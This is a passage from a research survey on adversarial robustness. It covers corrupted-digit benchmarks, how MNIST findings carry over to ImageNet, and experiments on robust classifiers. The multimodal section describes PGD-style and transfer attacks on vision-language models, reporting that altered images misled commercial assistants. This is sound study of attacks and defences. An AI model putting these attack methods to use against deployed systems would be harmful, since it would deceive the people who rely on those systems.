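| Fog | 91.7% | 65.2% | 50.1% |
| Motion blur | 93.7% | 93.5% | 92.4% |
| Shift | 56.3% | 53.8% | 60.4% |
| Edges only | 67.2% | 79.8% | 80.5% |

Adversarial training made networks worse at reading some kinds of altered digits but not others. Blur affected all three networks about equally, shifts were difficult for all of them, and the PGD-trained networks were better at reading digits reduced to their outlines. Brightness, impulse noise, the stripe and fog account for about four fifths of the net difference between the ordinary network and that of Mądry and colleagues.

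Mu and Gilmer attribute the losses to the thresholding that Mądry and colleagues' network had learned. Brightening the image or adding fog may raise the blank background above the threshold, so that it passes into the network along with the digit. An L∞ test at 0.3 would not reveal this, because it never raises the background far enough.

The compared networks had different architectures, so training may not explain the whole gap. The pattern across corruptions is better evidence for thresholding than the averages are. Mu and Gilmer also note that adversarial training improves accuracy on a similar set of corrupted CIFAR-10 photographs, where thresholding helps little.

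Training a classifier on corrupted digits makes it more accurate on the corruptions it has seen, but barely improves its accuracy on new ones. After Mu and Gilmer trained the ordinary network further on all 31 corruptions, it averaged 98.0% on them. When they left out one corruption at a time and tested on the one left out, average accuracy rose only from 90.4% to 91.7%.

Researchers still use Mu and Gilmer's MNIST-C, though not always in its original form. *Benchmarking Instance-Dependent Label Noise with Controlled Corruptions* (2026) applies its 15 corruption types, most of them at three strengths. *RECAP* (2026) uses the name MNIST-C for a different set of corruptions, which includes snow and frost and has five strengths for each, so its scores are not comparable with those on Mu and Gilmer's benchmark.

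## Which findings carry over to larger image models?

Ordinary networks are just as easy to fool with ImageNet photographs as with MNIST digits, and adversarial training still helps on photographs, though it reduces accuracy more than it does on digits. Most of the results that failed to carry over depended on nearly black-and-white pixels, blank margins or very small networks.

| Finding on MNIST | Carried over? | Deciding evidence |
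|---|---|---|
| Small chosen changes defeat ordinary networks | Yes | An ordinary ImageNet network with 76.5% clean accuracy has a robust accuracy of 0% |
| Weak attacks overstate robustness | Yes | AutoAttack lowered the reported robust accuracy of 48 out of 49 published defences |
| Robust training needs larger networks and more data | Yes | On ImageNet, the larger of two big networks was more robust only with a larger training set |
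| Searching a conditional GAN finds images that classifiers misread | Yes | A search of BigGAN produced 1,008 images on which robust classifiers disagree |
| Robust classifiers and people read some images differently | Yes | Robust ImageNet classifiers agreed with people 67.3% of the time, and people agreed with each other 81.3% of the time |
| Adversarial examples transfer | Yes | Images made without access to GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 misled all three |
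| Adversarial training gives high robust accuracy | In part | A very large ImageNet model reached 71.0%, at a much smaller budget per pixel |
| The data allow much more robust classifiers than exist | In part | The evidence comes from pictures of 32 by 32 pixels (CIFAR-10 and ImageNet10) |
| L∞ training gives little robustness under other norms | In part | An ImageNet model trained against L∞ changes kept 70.4% accuracy under an L2 attack and 46.7% under an L1 attack |
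| Adversarial training lowers accuracy on changes that nobody chose to mislead | In part | Robust versions of CLIP usually did worse than ordinary CLIP, but adversarial training helps on corrupted CIFAR-10 photographs |
| Adversarial training costs little clean accuracy | No | The average cost on ImageNet is 8.5 percentage points |
| Thresholding the pixels gives robustness | No | Thresholding filters made no significant difference on CIFAR-10 |
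| Simple statistics reveal adversarial examples | No | Several detectors that worked on digits failed on CIFAR-10 |
| A solver can check every test image exactly | No | Wong and Kolter considered even their faster bounds infeasible for ImageNet without further shortcuts |

### Robust accuracy on ImageNet

The usual ImageNet test allows an L∞ change of 4/255, which is four steps on the 255-step brightness scale. The most robust of the 21 robust classifiers that Reznik and colleagues used in their 2026 study was a Swin-L, a transformer with 197 million parameters. A transformer cuts a picture into patches and learns how to combine information from them. On a sample of 1,000 photographs, the Swin-L labelled 79.7% correctly when they were clean and 62.3% under AutoAttack. With a sample that small, the second figure could be off by about three points either way. On the 5,000 photographs that the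 public ranking RobustBench uses, a Swin-L from the same training study scored 78.9% and 59.6%.

In *Revisiting Adversarial Training at Scale*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2024) trained a larger model, a transformer with about a billion parameters, that did much better on those 5,000 photographs. It had 83.9% clean accuracy and 71.0% robust accuracy. Training it took roughly 15 times as much computation as training the previous best model.

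Training would have taken about 20 times more computation without two shortcuts, which were to use small images and a weak attack for most of the training. In the first stage, the network trained on 5.1 billion samples of 84 by 84 pixels, with an attack of two gradient steps. A much shorter second stage used about 45 million larger images and a three-step attack. In a test on a smaller network that had trained only on small images with a weak attack, adding a short second stage raised robust accuracy under PGD from 39.3% to 52.5%.

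Most of the training images came from the web and had captions instead of class labels. A separate network turned each caption into a vector. Training moved the image network's output for an attacked image closer to the vector for its own caption and away from the vectors for other captions. Adversarial training can therefore use far more images than anyone has labelled by hand.

Wang and colleagues also separated the effects of more data and larger networks. They trained the same network on an equal number of samples from the standard ImageNet set and from a version with ten times as many photographs. The larger, more varied set raised robust accuracy from 55.0% to 56.1%. A larger network did no better on the standard set (54.8%), but with longer training on the bigger set, it reached 60.5% and the smaller network 58.3%. This agrees with earlier work on small images, in which Mądry and colleagues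 found that robust digit classifiers need larger networks and Schmidt and colleagues argued that they need more examples. On ImageNet, real photographs from the web have so far helped much more than generated images, although Sehwag and colleagues tested far fewer generated images.

Adversarial training lowers clean accuracy much more on ImageNet than on MNIST. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) compared the clean accuracy of 30 robust ImageNet models from RobustBench with the published accuracy of the same architectures after ordinary training. The robust models were 8.5 percentage points less accurate on average, and the largest gap was 20.5 points. In the same comparison on MNIST, Mądry and colleagues' network lost 0.4 points.

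Robustness may reduce accuracy on ImageNet by more than Bunzel's comparison suggests. The ordinary networks used an older training recipe, while many of the robust ones were trained for longer and on more varied versions of each photograph, which would have helped an ordinary network too. But robust models' average accuracy on clean photographs has risen, from 62.6% for those published in 2019 to 77.4% for those from 2024, partly because researchers moved to better architectures.

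The most robust of the 30 models, a Swin-L with an extra operation called MeanSparse added after training, has a listed robust accuracy of 62.12%. This ImageNet figure could be too high, as it was for a similar model on CIFAR-10. RobustBench lists the CIFAR-10 model at 75.28% under AutoAttack, but an attack adapted to the added operation with BPDA lowered this to 73.10%, which is below the top entry's 73.71%. The ranking is also dated, since Bunzel found in July 2026 that its newest model was from 2024.

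Published figures have often fallen in this way. Croce and Hein tested 49 defences when they introduced AutoAttack in 2020, according to *Robust Deep Prototype Classifiers via Lipschitz Training* (2026). They found lower robust accuracy than reported for all but one. It was more than 10 points lower for 13 defences and more than 30 points lower for eight.

The ImageNet results are more favourable than the MNIST results on one point, which is how well training against L∞ changes protects against other kinds of change. Mądry and colleagues' digit network, trained only against L∞ changes, kept just 35% accuracy under L2 attacks. Wang and colleagues' largest ImageNet model was also trained only against L∞ changes, but it kept 70.4% accuracy with an L2 budget of 2, and 46.7% with a budget of 75 in the L1 norm, which adds up the sizes of all the changes.

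The L2 test on ImageNet was not obviously easier than the one on MNIST. Changing every pixel value by the full L∞ budget produces a change with an L2 length of 6.1 on ImageNet and 8.4 on MNIST. The L2 budget was 33% of that length on ImageNet and 18% on MNIST. A likely explanation is that the digit network relied on thresholding, which works only against small changes to each pixel. A network can't rely on thresholding for photographs, so what the ImageNet model learned seems less specific to one norm.

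### Why the budgets on MNIST and ImageNet are not comparable

A perturbation limit of 4/255 is about 0.016, a nineteenth of the 0.3 that is usual on MNIST. The size of the difference depends on how one measures the change to the image, so these limits alone don't show that a robust digit classifier withstands attacks 19 times as strong.

| Largest allowed change | MNIST, ε = 0.3 | ImageNet, ε = 4/255 |
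|---|---|---|
| Numbers in each image | 784 | 150,528 |
| Change to each number (L∞) | 0.3 | 0.016 |
| Euclidean length (L2) | 8.4 | 6.1 |
| Sum of all changes (L1) | 235 | 2,361 |

The two budgets are similar in L2, but the ImageNet budget is ten times as large in L1. For a linear classifier whose weights all have the same size, the L1 budget determines how far the attacker can move the score, as in the 784-pixel example used to explain FGSM.

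The L1 figure isn't a fair basis for comparison either. Suppose we enlarge a digit by replacing every pixel with a block of 14 by 14 identical pixels. The sum of the allowed changes grows 196-fold, but if the classifier first averages each block, the problem is exactly the same as before. Photographs lie between these cases, because neighbouring pixels are usually similar but not identical. We therefore can't convert one budget into the other with a single factor.

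The pixel values matter as well, because rounding undoes most of an attack on a digit but would destroy much of a photograph.

Perturbation budgets also differ in how reliably they preserve the correct label. Changing each pixel by up to 0.3 can turn some MNIST digits into others, so some of the "errors" on attacked digits may be correct answers. A change of 4/255 is hardly enough to turn a photograph of a dog into one of a truck, so errors on ImageNet at that budget are nearly always real.

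ImageNet also has 100 times as many classes as MNIST, including many breeds of dog. A classifier can confuse two similar breeds, an error with no close parallel among ten digits. The safest comparisons are therefore within one dataset, such as comparing the same network after ordinary and adversarial training. The training method that does better on MNIST can also do better on ImageNet, even if the size of the difference changes.

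### Searching BigGAN for images that divide robust classifiers

Attackers have also searched generators of photographs, such as StyleGAN2. The harder part is to find out what people see in the resulting images.

Reznik and colleagues did this in 2026 with images that set two robust classifiers against each other. Suppose they want classifier A to see a lion and classifier B to see a race car. They look for an image x that minimises

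−log A(lion | x) − log B(race car | x)

where each term contains the probability that one classifier gives to its assigned class. If both probabilities are 0.9, the sum is 0.21. If one of them drops to 0.1, the sum rises to 2.41, so the search can't succeed by satisfying only one classifier.

When Golan and colleagues changed pixels directly, the images on which two robust classifiers disagreed were often unrecognisable. A classifier that learned only to distinguish objects has no correct answer for an image that shows no object, so such images test its boundary between two classes less directly. Reznik and colleagues therefore searched only among images that BigGAN can produce. Each search adjusts the 128 numbers in the latent vector and two more that set how much of each class BigGAN mixes into the image. A limit on the latent vector's norm keeps it close to the vectors that BigGAN received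 in training.

In each of up to 500 rounds, the search draws 22 candidates from a bell-shaped distribution, generates their images, scores them, and shifts the distribution towards the best ones. It uses no gradients, so gradient masking can't affect it, and it would also work on a classifier accessed over the internet that returns only probabilities.

Reznik and colleagues targeted four robust ImageNet classifiers, two convolutional networks and two transformers, which form six pairs. They used eight classes, such as lion, golden retriever, container ship and race car, so there are 56 ways to assign a different class to each classifier in a pair. For each pair and assignment, they ran eight searches and kept the three images with the strongest disagreement, 1,008 in all. Only 17 of these required extra searches.

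Sixty people each judged 168 of the images, and ten people judged each image. For every image, they chose between the two assigned classes and reported whether they were certain, hesitating or guessing. The table gives the average share of individual answers that each predictor matched.

| Predictor | Agreement with a person's answer |
|---|---|
| The four classifiers, on images made to target them | 48.6% to 51.3% |
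| The same four, on images made to divide the others | 64.6% to 72.0% |
| 17 other robust classifiers | 67.3% (from 60.7% to 73.2%) |
| Another person | 81.3% |
| The majority of the other nine people | 85.9% |

The first row is weaker evidence than it looks, because the average over all four classifiers is 50% whatever people answer. The two targeted classifiers always give opposite answers, so each person agrees with exactly one of them, and the two percentages for each pair add up to 100.

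One classifier could still have had higher agreement than the others, for example if people had nearly always sided with Swin-L. Reznik and colleagues simulated people whose answers followed one classifier's probabilities, with a realistic amount of variation. Agreement with that classifier was then between 85.5% and 87.9%, even on the images that targeted it. None of the four classifiers came close to this with real people. Ambiguous images don't explain the result either, because agreement stayed between 45.3% and 54.5% on images that all ten people answered the same way.

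The stronger evidence comes from the 17 classifiers that were not used to make the images, because the method does not force their agreement with people to be low. They matched people's answers 14 percentage points less often than other people did (95% confidence interval 11.9 to 16.0) and agreed with each other only 67.2% of the time. These classifiers did better than the targeted ones on the same images, so much of the disagreement in the first row must be specific to the targeted classifiers. However, a gap between classifiers and people remained without targeting.

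Among the 17 classifiers, Reznik and colleagues found no significant correlation between agreement with human judgement and either clean or robust accuracy. With so few models, they could have missed a moderate correlation, but there was no sign that small gains on RobustBench would bring classifiers closer to human judgement.

The study didn't include ordinary classifiers for comparison, so it can't show whether adversarial training brought these networks closer to people. All of them were trained against L∞ perturbations, and one trained against L2 perturbations might be closer to people, as it was on MNIST. People also had only two options to choose from, and some may have seen something that matched neither.

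Generative classifiers might also behave more like people, as the ABS model did on MNIST, but Reznik and colleagues consider this an open question for ImageNet. They cite work from 2024 in which classifiers built from text-to-image models made errors similar to people's.

Two people disagreed on nearly one image in five, even with only two options to choose from. A researcher who searches BigGAN's latent space for adversarial examples therefore needs more human judgements per image than for digits, or has to discard many of the images as ambiguous.

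### Classifiers that are confident about noise

BigGAN kept the search close to pictures of objects. Without that restriction, a search can find, for almost any class, an image that looks like static but that an ordinary network confidently assigns to that class. *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* (Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli, 2026) measured how varied such images are and proposed that this variety gives rise to adversarial examples.

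They consider all the images to which a network gives, say, the class "cat" with a probability above 0.9. To collect samples, they start from random noise, with every pixel value drawn uniformly between 0 and 1, and follow the gradient until the network is confident enough. They then measure how many directions the samples vary in, using the participation ratio:

(λ₁ + … + λ_D)² / (λ₁² + … + λ_D²)

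Here D is the number of values in an image and each λ is the variance of the samples along one principal direction. If the samples vary equally in ten directions and not at all in the others, the ratio is 100/10 = 10. If they vary equally in all directions, the ratio is D.

A CIFAR-10 photograph has 3,072 values. For an ordinary network with 94.78% clean accuracy and no robustness, the ratio was about 3,060 for every class, compared with about 10 for real photographs of one class. A second measure, based on the distances between neighbouring samples, was at least 500 for the network and about 20 for real photographs.

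The difference was even larger at full size. An ordinary ImageNet network had a ratio of more than 130,000 out of 150,528, compared with about 20 for real photographs. The image encoder CLIP scores how well an image matches a text, rather than using a fixed list of classes. Salvatore and colleagues set a target score of 0.6, twice what a real photograph typically gets for a short description. CLIP's ratio was above 135,000, both for phrases such as "a photo of a bedroom" and for a meaningless string of letters. All the CLIP samples they show look like noise.

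To explain adversarial examples, they argue that a set of images that extends in nearly every direction must pass close to any given picture. In a simplified model, the set is an ellipsoid that extends in only d of the D directions. The expected squared distance from a random image to the ellipsoid then includes the term

(D − d) / 6

which is the contribution of the directions in which the ellipsoid has no extent. With D = 3,072, it is 509 for d = 20 and only 2 for d = 3,060.

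The explanation predicts that, for more robust networks, the ratio should be lower and images should be farther from their sets. Salvatore and colleagues tested both predictions on 18 CIFAR-10 networks, whose robust accuracies ranged from 0% to above 70%. The ratio fell as robust accuracy rose, reaching about 250 for the most robust networks. The distance from the starting noise to the first confidently classified image rose as the ratio fell. Robust ImageNet models showed the same two trends.

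The relation was very uneven. A network with 43% robust accuracy still had ratios between about 1,400 and 3,000, depending on the class, and its samples were unrecognisable. In a network with 71% robust accuracy, the samples for deer, dog and horse resembled those animals, and the ratios for these classes were between 80 and 140.

Salvatore and colleagues call these participation ratios "dimensions", but they describe how evenly the samples spread out. In the strict mathematical sense, the set of images with a probability above 0.9 has the full 3,072 dimensions for every network, robust or not. This is because a network's probabilities change continuously with the pixels, so any image in the set is surrounded by others that also exceed 0.9.

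That spread depends partly on where the search starts. Random noise has a participation ratio of 3,072. If a network becomes confident after a tiny change, the samples are still nearly the original noise, so their ratio must be close to 3,072 too. A high ratio and a short distance may therefore both show only that a small change is enough to make the network confident, in which case neither would explain the vulnerability. Salvatore and colleagues repeated the distance measurement from real photographs and found slightly shorter distances that closely followed those from noise, but this doesn't settle whether the ratio helps explain the vulnerability.

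The evidence across networks is also only a correlation. The 18 networks differ in architecture, training data and method, and none was trained to have a low ratio. Lowering the ratio directly and then measuring robust accuracy would test the explanation better.

The observation itself fits the meaningless images that Golan and colleagues had obtained from ordinary digit networks. It also fits the estimates of intrinsic robustness, since both suggest that the cause is what networks learn, not the spread of the data. Salvatore and colleagues ran no test on MNIST. Such a test would take little compute, because each image has only 784 pixel values and the network can be small. It could start the search from real digits as well as noise to show how much the starting point matters.

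### Multimodal models

Many current systems answer questions about images instead of choosing from a list of classes. In the open model LLaVA, a CLIP encoder turns the picture into lists of numbers, a small layer converts these into a form that a language model can use, and the language model writes the answer. An attacker can use the same kind of search as PGD, with a loss that covers the whole answer:

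maximise over ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε of −Σ log P(word t | earlier words, x + δ, question)

The sum runs over the words of the correct answer. In a targeted attack, the attacker chooses a false answer and makes its words as probable as possible.

Ordinary image encoders are as vulnerable to adversarial attacks as ordinary classifiers. *Dual Adversarial Fine-tuning for Enhancing Robustness of Large Vision Language Model* (2026) reports that LLaVA with its original CLIP encoder almost completely fails at a perturbation budget of 8/255. Adversarially trained encoders kept much more of their performance in the same test.

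Malik, Naseer and Khan (2026) studied how to make multimodal language models robust in *Investigating Adversarial Robustness of Multi-modal Large Language Models*, using a version of LLaVA with a 7-billion-parameter language model. Earlier defences had adversarially trained only the CLIP encoder, keeping its outputs close to the original ones so that the rest of the system still worked. Malik and colleagues started with encoders that already had large-scale adversarial training, including Wang and colleagues' models, and trained the rest of the system to work with them. Compared with the earlier defences, this raised a standard score for image captions by 28 points on average under strong attacks, and accuracy on questions about images by 11.7%.

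The kind of data used to train the encoder also mattered. Before building the full systems, Malik and colleagues fitted a linear map from each robust encoder's outputs to CLIP's and tested how well the result classified unfamiliar kinds of images under attack. Encoders trained adversarially on captioned images did well, while those trained only on ImageNet's labels did noticeably worse, even though they were robust ImageNet classifiers.

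Adversarial training of the whole system added another 1.9 points on captions and 4.3% on questions when it started from a robust encoder, but it made the system worse on both clean and attacked images when it started from ordinary CLIP. The MNIST experiments did not reveal this problem because all the layers of a small digit network are trained together from random weights. LLaVA's standard training changes only the connecting layer and the language model, which may be unable to correct errors in the encoder's output.

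Malik and colleagues tested a simpler defence, applying strong random transformations to each image before giving it to an ordinary LLaVA. The model's performance under attack rose from near zero to about the level of the robust systems. However, the attacker knew the model's weights but not that the image would be transformed, and defences tested only against unaware attackers have a poor record on both digits and photographs. An attacker who averaged the gradient over the same transformations, as researchers do when they test diffusion purifiers, might undo much of the gain.

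Attackers don't have the weights of commercial models, so they have to rely on transfer. *Where Can We Fool the Model's Mind?* (October 2026) shows that this still works against some of them. In one example, GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 all described an altered picture of a pizza in terms of elephants and their surroundings. In another, all three described a panda as a dog. These are selected examples, so they show that adversarial images can transfer to such models but not how often. They also extend to larger models the transfer that Szegedy and colleagues had found between small digit networks.

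As with digits, these models' robustness to small perturbations does not generally extend to other kinds of change. *Beyond Standard Benchmarks* (2026) tested vision-language models on classification, segmentation and question answering, using images made difficult by natural variation rather than computed perturbations. Adversarially trained versions of CLIP did worse than ordinary CLIP in most cases. Mu and Gilmer also found that their PGD-trained digit networks did worse on average than an ordinary one, but they attributed this to thresholding, which is unlikely to be the cause in CLIP.
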